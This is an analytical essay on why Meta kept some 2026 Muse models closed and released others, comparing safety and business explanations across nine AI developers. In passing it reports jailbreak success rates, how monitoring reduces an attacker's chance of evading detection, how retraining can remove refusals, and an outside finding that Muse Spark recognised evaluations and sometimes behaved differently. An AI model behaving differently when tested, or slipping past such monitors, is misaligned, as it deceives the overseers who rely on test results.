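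The arrival of new managers is the explanation that best fits the July date. Wang joined in June and was discussing a closed model within about a month. But he needed Zuckerberg's approval. Zuckerberg had hired him because Llama 4 disappointed, and if it had succeeded, Wang would probably not have been at Meta to suggest closing its successor. CNBC's sources called Llama 4's failure a significant catalyst for the change. Wang and his colleagues may have determined how quickly Meta moved towards a closed model, but they had the opportunity because of Llama 4's weak results.

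It is harder to tell whether fear of risk influenced the decision. Zuckerberg publicly gave safety as a reason on 30 July, about three weeks after the talks and sixteen days after the press reported them. The timing does not prove that he invented this reason to justify a decision made on other grounds, because he had said in 2024 that he might withhold a dangerous model, and people often worry privately before they say so. However, none of the reports about the July talks identifies a dangerous ability or an alarming test result that prompted them. Meta's engineers were worried that Behemoth, the company's strongest model at the time, was not good enough.

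Wang did describe such results in June 2026, two months after Meta launched Muse Spark. He said the model had triggered "high-risk areas" early in its training, particularly for biological risk, according to Mint's *Mark Zuckerberg paid $14billion for Alexandr Wang's AI*. His laboratory was only weeks old in July 2025, so those results almost certainly came too late to start that month's talks. They could still have affected whether Meta published the weights once the model was ready.

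## Which models Meta kept closed and which it opened in 2026

Meta kept Muse Spark closed even though it trailed rival models, so the decision does not fit a simple commercial rule of closing models when Meta is ahead and opening them when it is behind. In June 2026, two months after the launch, Wang told a Bloomberg conference that the model was "not at the tier of the leading frontier models", Observer reported. Meta had also been behind with most of its Llama models, which it gave away.

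### Muse Spark

Muse Spark was much closer to the leading models than Llama 4 had been. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines many test results into one score called the Intelligence Index. According to The Decoder, Muse Spark scored 52, behind only models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic. Llama 4 Maverick had scored 18 a year earlier.

But Muse Spark was weak at the work businesses were paying for. Wang acknowledged that it trailed in coding, and according to Mint, the Financial Times found that Meta employees who tried it for writing software still preferred Anthropic's Claude. Meta did not yet sell access to it, so publishing the weights would have lost the company little revenue at the time. Any commercial reason for keeping the weights closed must therefore lie in Meta's plans for later versions. A company that plans to charge for its next model may not want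 customers to get used to a free one, or rivals to study a model that took nine months of work on new training methods.

Wang gave a different reason in June, when he discussed the biological-risk warnings during the model's training. He said Meta has many ways to reduce such risks when it puts a model in its own product, but "it's much harder to do that when you open-source the model".

### What Meta's tests found

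Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April, supports Wang on the main point. Meta rated the model as high risk for chemical and biological weapons before safeguards, meaning it could not rule out that the model would materially help someone carry out an attack. Meta published this finding five weeks before Wang's interview, so he did not invent it to answer questions about openness.

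Wang also said that "a number of risks were elevated". He was describing early training. In its report on the finished model, Meta rated the risks of hacking and loss of control as moderate or lower. Muse Spark solved 65 percent of Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, compared with 93 percent for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6.

The report also compares Muse Spark with three unnamed open models on abilities that could help someone use a chemical or biological weapon. On biological threats, the best of them scored 56 and Muse Spark scored 50. Muse Spark led by 67 to 53 on chemical threats, and the two tied at 92 on carrying out an operation. An attacker interested in biology could therefore already download a model that did about as well as Muse Spark on these tests.

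Meta could have used this to argue for release under its 2025 rules, but not under the ones it adopted the day before the launch, which leave existing AI out of the comparison. Nobody can force Meta to publish a model, so it hardly needed an excuse to keep one closed. Still, a safety reason was useful after years of praising openness, and a cynic might say that Meta tightened its rules just when it wanted such a reason.

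Meta reduced the rating to moderate with three kinds of safeguard. The model refuses dangerous requests, other systems detect and deter people who keep trying, and Meta monitors behaviour over longer periods. Only the refusals come with the weights. Meta also filtered dangerous material out of the training data. This helps in a published model too, but someone with the right documents can train the model on the missing material.

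Refusals alone were not very reliable. When an automated attacker adapted its requests over several messages, it got Muse Spark to break Meta's general content rules 45 percent of the time, compared with 32 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Monitoring can make up for much of this weakness. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plan requires 20 dangerous questions and Meta has an independent 20 percent chance of noticing each one. The chance of asking all 20 unnoticed is

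0.8²⁰ ≈ 1 percent.

With a downloaded copy, nobody is watching and the attacker can keep trying until the model answers.

Apollo Research, an outside group that tests AI systems, found that Muse Spark was more likely than any other model it had examined to recognize that it was being evaluated. A model that behaves better during tests can look safer than it is. Meta investigated and found that this recognition had affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which measured dangerous abilities.

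Meta thus had a documented safety reason to withhold Muse Spark's weights, but it might not have published them even if the tests had gone well. Wagner and Griffin reported that by December 2025 it was already considering a closed model that it could sell. On launch day, Wang said Meta planned to open-source future versions, according to The Decoder. Since later versions would probably be more capable, Meta must have expected either to make them safer to publish or to have less reason to keep them closed.

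### Paid access and rising risk

Meta began selling access to Muse Spark with version 1.1 on 9 July, when it published *Introducing Muse Spark 1.1*. By the time it offered version 1.3, it was advertising its API as a "public preview" with wider global access.

In its *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026), Meta could no longer rule out that the new model posed a high hacking risk before safeguards, and its earlier finding on chemical and biological risks remained. Meta decided that its safeguards reduced all of these risks to moderate, and released the model.

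As its models became more dangerous, Meta gave more people access to them, but through a service it controlled. A company could reasonably do this out of caution or to charge customers, and the two aims did not conflict.

Muse Spark 1.2 followed on 5 August, together with the coding tool Muse Code. Meta had greatly increased the model's training on coding and trained it to work with Muse Code, according to the launch post quoted in *Introducing Muse Code and Muse Spark 1.2* (Willison, 2026). Coding had been Muse Spark's main weakness as a product for businesses, so by August Meta had more to lose by giving its best model away.

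### Muse Glimmer and the August promise

Five days later, Meta published Muse Glimmer, the small model with 30 billion weights. Both explanations predict this. Releasing it probably added little danger, and few customers who needed Muse Spark 1.2 would have settled for a model that runs on a home computer. Developers could still get used to Meta's tools and build on them.

Meta's promise that day is more informative. Lambert (2026), in *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, recalled Wang saying that the company was preparing to release the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. Zuckerberg promised the same. Muse Spark 1.2 was then Meta's best model and less than a week old, so Meta was not simply releasing a model it had outgrown.

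Even so, Meta could expect to have a better model by the time it kept the promise. Wang had called the first Muse Spark an "appetizer" in June and said Meta was already training the main course. Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic* that Meta had released Muse Spark 1.3 by 2 September and would not say whether it would open the weights.

Unless Meta already had safety test results for an open version in August, it promised the release before it knew whether the model would pass. It could still have cancelled, though that would have been somewhat embarrassing.

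### Muse Wonder and the best open models

Muse Wonder, which Meta launched on 12 October, put the company among the leaders. Hindustan Times' *Meta believes Muse Wonder and Muse Wonder Full models have touched the* gives the Artificial Analysis scores of Wonder and its closed rivals. SiliconANGLE's *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family* (2026) gives scores for Chinese models from a comparison that Xiaomi cited in September, and VentureBeat reported DeepSeek's score the same month.

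*Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, September to November 2026*

| Model | Developer | Score | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 58 | Closed |
| Muse Wonder Full | Meta | 56 | Closed |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 53 | Closed |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Google | 53 | Closed |
| Muse Wonder | Meta | 52 | Closed |
| MiMo-V2.6-Pro | Xiaomi | 46 | Open |
| GLM-5.3 | Z.ai | 45 | Open |
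| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 44 | Open |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | DeepSeek | 39 | Open |
| Muse Spark Open | Meta | About 39 | Open |
| Muse Ember | Meta | 36 | Closed at launch |

The figure for Muse Spark Open is an estimate. Lambert places the model near DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, behind GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, and above Mistral Large 4, a French model that scored 38. These scores can't be compared with Muse Spark's April score of 52, because Artificial Analysis has since changed the index.

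The index mostly measures useful work and provides little direct evidence of danger, so it is a better guide to what Meta could charge for than to the risks of releasing a model.

Both explanations predict that Meta would keep Wonder closed. It was Meta's most capable model, and therefore probably its most dangerous, and the first that could compete for the best-paying customers. According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company offered Wonder through the API and reserved Wonder Full for Muse Code subscribers. Meta also planned to use Wonder to develop specialized models for its personal agent.

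Constantin (2026) reports in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier* that Meta's launch announcement gave no reason for keeping Wonder's weights closed, and that Meta had not said whether it might publish them later. Meta did not name a failed safety test. If it had found Wonder too dangerous to publish, it could have said so and earned some credit for restraint. But it might also have stayed silent because it had no plans to release an open version and so had not yet tested one.

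### What changed by October

Three days after Wonder's launch, Meta released Muse Spark Open. The title of PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this was version 1.2. Meta had kept the first Muse Spark closed in April and opened a stronger one in October, so something other than the model's ability must have changed.

The models had not obviously become less dangerous. Before safeguards, Muse Spark 1.1 was rated riskier than the original, and Muse Spark 1.2 was better still at coding, a skill that also helps with hacking.

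Meta's explanation is that it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training because open weights carried their own considerations. It reported strong safeguards in the areas it measured and said the model met the thresholds for release. According to the documentation Lambert quoted, the training made the model more resistant to misuse when it runs without outside filters. Meta still recommended adding them.

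This training made the model perform worse, though observers disagreed about how much. Some suspected severe damage, because Muse Spark Open came out after Muse Spark 1.3 but performed worse. Lambert thought it much more likely that Meta had started from version 1.2 and that the training had lowered its score on the index by about one point. A company unconcerned about misuse would have had little reason to accept even that loss, except to protect its reputation or comply with its published rules.

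It is less clear how much protection the training provides. It would stop many people who download the model and ask it for something dangerous, but it would be less effective against a skilled group that retrains the model, and Meta gave developers the tools to do that. PyTorch described support for both training on examples and reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. These methods let a hospital adapt the model to its records, but they also let an attacker reward it for answering questions it was taught to refuse.

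The extra training could fully explain the release only if the risk stayed moderate even after someone tried to undo that training. Refusal scores for the original copy cannot show whether it would.

Wonder's arrival explains the timing more easily. Muse Spark Open trails the weaker version of Wonder by roughly 13 points, so few customers who needed Meta's best model would find the free one good enough. Muse Spark Open runs on chips from AMD, Apple, Intel and Nvidia, and this kind of software support was one of the benefits Zuckerberg described in 2024.

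The three-day interval is probably not a coincidence, but it does not prove that Meta was protecting Wonder's revenue. Companies often group announcements to get more attention. Meta had been selling the stronger Muse Spark 1.3 since early September, so if it needed only a better paid product, it could have published version 1.2 six weeks earlier. It may have needed those weeks to finish safety training, or version 1.3 may have been so similar to 1.2 that customers would have switched to the free model.

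Meta also faced new competition from Moonshot's Kimi K3, released in July, and Z.ai's GLM-5.3, released in August. Both outscored Muse Spark Open. Businesses could already get a free model of that strength, so Meta would lose fewer sales by releasing another. Attackers probably could too, which reduced the harm that Meta's release could add. Meta's April rules did not let the company lower a risk rating for that reason, but its leaders may still have found it reassuring.

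Meta might have refused to publish Muse Spark 1.2 without the safety training, and might also have delayed it if Wonder, the stronger product, had not been ready. The commercial change is easier to verify from public evidence because Wonder's price and performance are visible, while the value of the safety training depends on how well it withstands attempts to remove it.

### Wang's rule for the most advanced models

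When Meta released Muse Spark Open, Wang said that the company usually keeps its most advanced technology closed for reasons of safety and performance, according to TechCentral.ie, which cited Bloomberg.

The most natural reading of "performance" is that Meta does not want to give away its best-performing models, which is a commercial reason. Wang may instead have meant that stronger models are more dangerous, which would make it part of the safety reason, or that very large models are hard for outsiders to run.

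The safety part of the rule is also odd, because a model can stop being Meta's most advanced without becoming any less able to help somebody make a weapon. Muse Spark 1.2 was the company's most advanced model on 5 August. By October Meta had launched better ones, but Muse Spark 1.2 could still do as much for an attacker as before.

Waiting can nevertheless make a release safer. Meta could watch how customers used Muse Spark 1.2 for ten weeks, find weaknesses and train the model to resist some of them. Defenders also had time to use newer models to repair their software. These are good reasons to delay publication, but the right delay would depend on how fast people find and fix problems, and it would end when Meta had a better model to sell only by coincidence.

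Meta described Muse Spark Open in more generous terms than Wang did, writing that "we want everyone to have access to the best models", although it had put two better models behind a paywall three days earlier.

### Muse Ember

Muse Ember, the small model of 9 November, is harder to explain with Wang's rule. It was far from Meta's most advanced model and scored slightly below Muse Spark Open, which anyone could already download. If ability had decided which models Meta opened, Meta should have been at least as willing to release Ember's weights.

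Ember's appeal is its low price. Meta reported that Ember matched the best score of Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's small model, at about a third of the cost per task. According to Mint's *Meta takes on OpenAI and Anthropic with Muse Ember AI model* (2026), Meta also estimated that Ember costs 14 cents per task in the Artificial Analysis tests, about one-seventeenth of the $2.39 for Muse Spark 1.3.

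If Ember were free to download, customers who chose it for its price could easily move to another host. Muse Spark Open is much larger and harder to run, so fewer customers can leave Meta by running it themselves.

Ember also helps Meta sell Wonder. Meta says Wonder plans the work and Ember handles the volume. If Ember were free, a customer could just as easily pair it with a planning model from Anthropic or OpenAI. Google and Oracle also sell access to Wonder, Muse Spark and Ember through their cloud services, so Meta can now reach those companies' customers without publishing the models.

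Meta may also have had safety reasons. It used Wonder Full in Ember's training, and Ember may have learned some of Wonder Full's dangerous abilities. An overall score cannot rule this out, because a model may be mediocre at office work and still be strong in biology. But Meta had made Glimmer from a bigger model and published it on launch day, so using a stronger closed model in training does not by itself make a small model unfit for release.

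Meta may need more time to prepare an open version of Ember, as it did with Muse Spark 1.2. Still, Ember is better evidence for the commercial explanation than Wonder, because revenue gives Meta a clear reason to keep Ember closed and Meta has not named a risk that would justify doing so.

### The case for American open models

Meta and its supporters also have a national reason for openness. Chinese companies had been publishing most of the strongest open models, and businesses worldwide were building on them. Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026) presented Muse Spark Open as a response. According to TechCentral.ie, Wang predicted that open source would dominate AI and said its centre of gravity should remain in the United States.

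Lambert counted more than 20 open models from Chinese companies that were better than the best Western one, apart from those that Meta and the American start-up Reflection had just announced. He estimated that these two companies had roughly halved the gap between American and Chinese open models. He also found that Western open models attract many more users than Chinese models of similar size and ability, so Muse Spark Open could become popular even though it was not the best.

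A country may gain when others use its open models. Programmers learn the tools that go with them, chipmakers support them, and businesses depend less on a foreign developer that might hide a weakness in a model or train it to avoid certain subjects. But anyone can use an open model, so a Chinese developer can learn as much from Muse Spark Open as an American one can. Wang also welcomed foreign use. This argument for open models is therefore much more about influence and standards than about keeping technology away from China.

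The national argument cannot explain which models Meta opened. Meta could have put an open American model ahead of the Chinese ones by releasing Wonder Full, which scored about ten points above the best open Chinese model. Instead, it sold Wonder Full and released Muse Spark Open, which narrowed the gap but still trailed the Chinese model by about seven points. Either the danger of releasing Wonder or the revenue from selling it must have mattered more to Meta than overtaking China.

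Meta's licence also works against this aim. It requires large hosting companies to negotiate with Meta, and products that use the model must display "Built with Muse". Lambert thought such terms were an unnecessary risk for a company trying to win back developers, although he expected many people to ignore them.

When Meta released Glimmer in August, Zuckerberg urged the United States to lower its barriers to open models, according to the Hindustan Times' *Meta's newest open-weight AI model 'Muse Glimmer' launched* (2026).

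Looser limits on distillation and training data could help American open models catch up, because American developers that avoid training on competitors' outputs and pay for copyrighted books are at a disadvantage against foreign developers that do not. They would especially suit Meta, which had trained on the outputs of open models from Google, OpenAI and Alibaba, and which authors had sued for using pirated books.

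Permission to distil rivals' models helps a company that is behind more than it helps the leader, which has less to learn from them. Meta was behind until October. Looser copyright rules would help it build closed models as much as open ones, since both are trained on the same kinds of text. A government that wanted to encourage only open models could limit these concessions to developers who publish their weights. Meta would then have to choose between using the concessions for Wonder and charging for it.

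Critics such as Matt Lane of Fight for the Future had already accused Meta more broadly of self-interest. A policy can serve both Meta and the country, so the accusation does not refute the case for American open models. But it is a good reason to judge that case by what Meta publishes, and by November 2026 Meta was selling the models that could have best supported the case instead of publishing them.

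## What other developers' releases say about belief and business

Other developers' releases give a rough idea of what Zuckerberg might have done if he had feared AI more, or if Meta had earned its money differently, which Meta's own record cannot show. Some of these developers' leaders say AI could wipe out humanity and others dismiss the idea, and their companies include an online retailer and a chipmaker.

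In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Signing it was one clear way to show concern publicly. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's AI laboratory, signed it, but Zuckerberg did not.

*Nine developers in late 2026*

| Developer | Leader's stated view of catastrophic risk | Main source of revenue | Best model's weights public? | Lesser models' weights public? |
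|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Altman signed the extinction statement | ChatGPT subscriptions and API access | No | Some (gpt-oss, 2025) |
| Anthropic | Amodei signed it | Access to its models, mostly for businesses | No | No |
| Google | Hassabis signed it | Advertising, then cloud computing | No | Yes (Gemma) |
| xAI | Musk has put the chance of AI ending humanity at 10 to 20 percent | Subscriptions and API access; part of SpaceX | No | Some older ones (Grok-1, Grok 2.5) |
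| Nvidia | Huang calls doom warnings harmful | Chips | Yes (Nemotron) | Yes |
| Mistral | Arthur Mensch has likened talk of human-level AI to religion | Access to models and contracts with businesses and governments | Yes for Mistral Large 3 (December 2025) | Most |
| DeepSeek | Liang Wenfeng has said little in public | Cheap API access; a hedge fund backs it | Yes | Yes |
| Moonshot AI | Yang Zhilin has said little in public | Subscriptions and API access | Yes (Kimi K3), with conditions for large hosts | Yes |
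| Alibaba | Eddie Wu presents superintelligence as a benefit | Online shopping and cloud computing | Yes for Qwen3.8-Max, by Reuters' account | Yes |

At first sight, leaders' beliefs about risk predict very well whether a developer publishes the weights of its best models. All four developers whose leaders warn of catastrophe keep their best models closed, while the five that have published theirs have leaders who dismiss the danger or rarely discuss it. Revenue seems to be a worse predictor, because Mistral and Moonshot sell access to models that anyone can download.

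Meta doesn't fit this pattern, because Zuckerberg withheld the weights of his best model while still arguing against the doomsayers. Mistral and Alibaba have also changed their practice without any known change in their leaders' views. Mistral released the weights of its first model in 2023, kept the first Mistral Large closed in February 2024 and released the weights of Mistral Large 3 in December 2025. Alibaba sold Qwen3-Max, its best model of September 2025, without releasing the weights, but in August 2026 Reuters counted Qwen3.8-Max among the leading open-weight models, in a report carried by The Straits Times. A developer can therefore close its best model without fearing AI, and the four worried leaders might have closed theirs for business reasons anyway.

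### OpenAI's tests and the release of gpt-oss

OpenAI has cited both danger and competition as reasons for secrecy. In 2019 it held back the largest version of GPT-2, an early language model, for fear of misuse, and published it nine months later. It then released no language model weights for almost six years. Ilya Sutskever, then its chief scientist, told The Verge in March 2023 that competition was a more pressing reason than safety for keeping the details of GPT-4 secret. He expected safety to become more important as models improved.

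Eleven days after DeepSeek released R1, Altman told Reddit users that OpenAI had been on the "wrong side of history" (Goldman, 2025, *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*) about open source. He added that not everyone at OpenAI agreed with him. In July 2025 he postponed the open-weight model OpenAI had promised so that it could undergo more safety tests, because OpenAI could not take the weights back once they were released.

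OpenAI designed the tests to show what a skilled attacker could do with the weights. Its researchers trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as they could make it, according to *Estimating worst case frontier risks of open weight LLMs*. For biology, they used tasks related to creating a threat and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they had it solve security puzzles in a coding environment. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025) reports that these altered versions no longer refused requests but did not reach the "High" level in the company's safety rules. Three outside groups reviewed the method, and OpenAI said the results informed its decision to publish.

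Meta reported nothing this demanding for Llama 3, so the tests are good evidence that OpenAI took misuse seriously. They do not explain why it chose to release this particular model. Even after the hostile training, gpt-oss did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI had also rated below High in both areas. OpenAI may have kept o3 closed because it worried that the same training would raise the model to High, but it was also earning money from o3.

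gpt-oss was a much cheaper model to give away. The larger of its two versions roughly matched o4-mini, one of OpenAI's smaller paid models, on the main reasoning tests and ran on a single data center chip. The smaller version needed only 16 gigabytes of memory. OpenAI told developers who wanted images or built-in tools that its API was still the best option, and it launched GPT-5, a far stronger closed model, two days later. Meta did much the same when it released Muse Spark Open three days after Muse Wonder.

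OpenAI thus seems to have treated safety as a condition for release and picked a model whose release would cost it few sales. It has not released weights regularly, and it did not mention downloadable weights in its release announcements from late September to early November 2026.

### Why Anthropic publishes nothing

Altman and Amodei have made similar public statements about danger. Fortune (2026) reported that in June 2026 both signed a letter asking Congress to require checks on sales of synthetic materials that could be used in a biological weapon. In late July, Amodei and OpenAI's current chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed a call for governments to develop ways to slow AI research done by AI.

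Leading AI developers took different positions on open weights. On 24 July, 25 companies published a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, urging Washington not to restrict downloadable models. Microsoft led the effort and OpenAI signed later, according to Willison's *Open letters about AI development* (2026). More than 270 companies and organizations, including Google, had signed by the time Microsoft stopped adding names. Anthropic did not sign, and Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) called it the only frontier laboratory to decline.

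The letter did not oblige anyone to publish a model, so OpenAI's and Google's signatures are weak evidence of what either company would do with its own weights.

Three days after the letter appeared, Amodei replied in a statement from Anthropic that the company had never advocated a ban on open weights and that models without dangerous abilities were "a public good". But he doubted, especially for biology, the letter's claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He wanted mandatory safety tests for every sufficiently capable model, open or closed, to determine whether openness added risk.

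Critics saw a business motive. One critic quoted by The Next Web said that open weights compete with Anthropic's "corporate economic strategy". Amodei's other two proposals, tighter controls on chips for China and a crackdown on large-scale distillation, would hinder Anthropic's competitors. But he had held these views for years, and he opposed a ban on Chinese open models even though he admitted that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition.

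We cannot tell from Anthropic's best models whether fear of catastrophe or revenue is the stronger motive, because both are reasons to keep those models closed. Its small models are better evidence, because if harmless open models are a public good, concern about catastrophe does not explain why Anthropic has never released the weights of even a weak or outdated Claude. OpenAI and Google share that concern and have released the weights of small models.

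A difference in customers may explain it. Much of OpenAI's revenue comes from ChatGPT subscriptions, which free models threaten less, whereas Anthropic sells mostly to businesses and has a lot of revenue to lose. The Wall Street Journal put Anthropic's revenue for the second quarter of 2026 at $11.6 billion, compared with $6.7 billion for OpenAI, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches GPT-6.1 Sol at one-fifth the price after scrapping Astra upgrade*. Anthropic may also think that preparing a free model would waste its researchers' time.

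### Musk and Zuckerberg

Musk and Zuckerberg are the most useful pair for testing whether leaders' beliefs about AI risk explain their release decisions. They had argued publicly about AI doom since 2017, yet by late 2026 they had nearly the same release policy, selling their best models and giving away some weaker ones.

In March 2024 Musk told a conference that AI had perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance of ending humanity. The same month, xAI published Grok-1, a model with 314 billion weights, under the Apache 2.0 licence. Musk had just sued OpenAI, accusing it of abandoning its promise of openness, so a closed Grok would have been embarrassing. In August 2025 xAI released Grok 2.5, which Musk described as its best model of the previous year, while selling the newer Grok 4. The licence barred others from using Grok 2.5 to train competing models.

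Musk said then that Grok 3 would follow in about six months. In February 2026, when those six months were nearly up, a user asked whether xAI would open Grok 3, and Musk answered "Yes", according to LatestLY's *Grok 3 Model To Be Open Sourced by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). In July 2026 xAI opened the code of Grok Build, its coding tool, but not the model behind it. Infobae's *Elon Musk libera la herramienta de programación de Grok* (2026) links that decision to privacy complaints after researchers found the tool copying users' private code to xAI's computers.

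xAI and Meta have more in common commercially than their leaders do in their views. Both came to language models after OpenAI and wanted developers' attention, and both belong to companies with other large sources of income. This pair therefore favours the commercial explanation. Musk may sincerely fear AI and think that year-old models are harmless, which would also fit his releases. But then fear has not made him noticeably more restrictive than Zuckerberg.

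### Google and Meta from 2023 to 2025

Google is the best counterexample to the business explanation. Like Meta, it earns most of its revenue from advertising, yet it kept Gemini closed while Meta released the weights of its best Llama models. Belief could explain the difference, since Hassabis had signed the extinction statement and Zuckerberg had not.

Business could also explain why Google kept its strongest model closed and made smaller ones free, since it had a cloud service to sell and a search engine to protect from AI assistants. Meta moved close to the same policy in 2026, when it began to sell access to its own models. Zuckerberg did not have to adopt Hassabis's view of extinction risk to make that change.

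### Nvidia gives away what it does not sell

The leaders of Nvidia and Meta hold similar views, and their companies earn money in different ways. Huang and Zuckerberg both opposed a slowdown in 2026, but Nvidia publishes the weights of its strongest Nemotron models and much of their training data, while Meta sells access to Muse Wonder.

Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) argued that a company's source of income helps predict its position, and pointed out that every model people run creates demand for chips. Nvidia gives away models but keeps much of CUDA proprietary, and this software makes it hard for programmers to switch to other companies' chips. This fits Spolsky's theory, which predicts that a company will give away the complement and protect its main product.

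The comparison is imperfect because Nemotron is also weaker than Wonder, and Huang might hesitate to publish the world's leading model. *Major tech firms urge US to embrace open weight models* (Ergocun, 2026) quotes him as saying that the world needs "both frontier closed models and frontier open models", but for the same reason, this position has not yet required Nvidia to give anything up.

Companies' positions on the July letter matched their business interests less closely than some reports suggested. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter* said that none of the original signatories sold access to a closed frontier model. But Meta, one of those signatories, had begun selling access to Muse Spark 1.1 fifteen days before the letter. The article's claim is correct only if Muse Spark 1.1 was not a frontier model, and it probably wasn't.

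### Chinese developers and national policy

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave his reasons for openness in a July 2024 interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr. He said that secrecy protects a company only briefly when a technology is changing fast, and that even OpenAI could not stop others from catching up. He described openness as more cultural than commercial, and said it earns a company respect and attracts talented people. He could take this view because his hedge fund, High-Flyer, funded DeepSeek's research.

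Liang has been silent about catastrophe, so his beliefs are uncertain, but DeepSeek's conduct gives some indication of them. Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek* reports that the documentation for V3.2, released in December 2025, did not mention any safety testing before the launch. DeepSeek may have tested the model without publishing the results, as the article acknowledges, but a company that greatly feared misuse would have had good reason to test and to say so.

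Moonshot has no hedge fund behind it, yet it released Kimi K3's weights within weeks of launching the model. The file is about 1.4 terabytes, so very few customers can run the model themselves, according to Digital Trends' *China’s Moonshot just handed developers a near-frontier AI model to download*. Most must rent it from Moonshot or from a host that may owe Moonshot a share of its revenue. A developer can therefore still earn money from a very large open model. Alibaba has a simpler commercial reason to release Qwen, because it rents customers the computers they run it on.

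A developer's location also affects whether it releases weights. Many foreign businesses will not send confidential data to computers in China, so a Chinese developer may be able to win them as users only if they can run the model elsewhere. American export controls also limit the chips Chinese companies can buy to run models for customers. The Chinese government has encouraged open source in its national plans, including the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025. The three Chinese developers might publish less if they were based in California, whatever their leaders believed.

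### A statistical test of release decisions

In *Open Sourcing GPTs*, Habibi (2025) used data on 86 language models to estimate how a model's chance of open release varied with its lead. He measured the lead at each model's launch, as the gap between its score on MMLU, a broad exam marked out of 100, and the score of the best open model.

A lead ten points larger was associated with a 10 to 11 percentage point lower chance of release. For-profit developers were about 18 percentage points less likely to publish than non-profit ones. Google, Meta and Microsoft were 21 percentage points more likely to publish than other companies, which puts them slightly above the non-profits. Habibi's explanation is that these three have many products that can use outsiders' improvements, while a start-up needs to sell access right away.

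This supports the commercial explanation less strongly than it appears to, because a cautious company might behave the same way. A model far ahead of the best free one could give attackers new capabilities, while one that is only slightly better adds little danger.

Another of Habibi's results separates the two motives a little better. Once he accounted for a model's lead over open rivals, its score made almost no difference to its chance of release. If developers had mainly feared what models could do, they should have kept stronger models closed more often, even when open rivals were just as strong. But the estimate is too imprecise to rule out an effect of about 6 percentage points for every ten points of score. The models also predate 2025, and few people at the time thought any of them could help cause a catastrophe.

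Habibi had no measure of what leaders believed, so he could not compare belief with business directly. He also calculated his margins of error as if each of the 86 models were a separate decision, although a few companies made many of the models. Meta alone may account for much of the Big Tech result.

Habibi found some evidence that publishing brings benefits. Language model researchers became 40 to 140 percent more active on GitHub after Meta announced LLaMA, compared with programmers outside AI. GPT-4 came out less than three weeks after LLaMA, but an estimate that stopped the day before GPT-4's release still showed an increase. He left out Meta's own employees, so the result does not show how much Meta gained.

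A newer theoretical paper, *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (2025), argues that this kind of activity can also help competitors, because the tools and experience customers build up around one open model may make it easier for them to switch to another. The paper treats openness as a choice that depends on a developer's competitive position and business prospects. That explanation fits Mistral's and Alibaba's policy changes better than a fixed belief does.

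### Weak models and the strongest ones

Fear of catastrophe has done little to stop developers from publishing weaker models. OpenAI, Google and xAI have all done so under leaders who warn of disaster, and Anthropic is the only one of the nine developers that has not. A developer's commercial position is a better predictor of whether it publishes such models than its leader's opinions are, although OpenAI's tests show that concern can affect how a company prepares a release.

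For the strongest models, beliefs about risk and business interests usually favor the same release decision. In Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), the four highest-ranked models on 1 September were closed, and the next four were open or their developers had promised to open them. The companies at the top had the most to sell, and most had leaders who said they were worried about AI's risks. Companies further behind had less to lose by releasing their weights and less reason to think that their models added danger.

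The nine decisions in the table were also not fully independent. DeepSeek's success prompted Altman to reconsider, two of Mistral's founders had helped build LLaMA at Meta, and Meta adopted the same revenue threshold for hosts as Moonshot. Some of these companies may have published weights mainly because a competitor had.

Public statements are also imperfect evidence of what leaders believe. Anthropic warns investors of "existential risks to humanity" in its prospectus, but lawyers try to list every possible risk in such documents. Huang and Zuckerberg may worry more than they admit, and Altman may worry less than he says.

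None of the nine developers combines a leader who fears AI's risks, the world's best model and a business that would gain from giving that model away. Such a developer would be the most informative case, because if it kept its model closed, fear would be the likely reason. Nvidia's business gains from giving models away, but its leader lacks that fear and it doesn't have the best model. Anthropic and OpenAI have worried leaders and leading models, but they make their money by selling access to those models.
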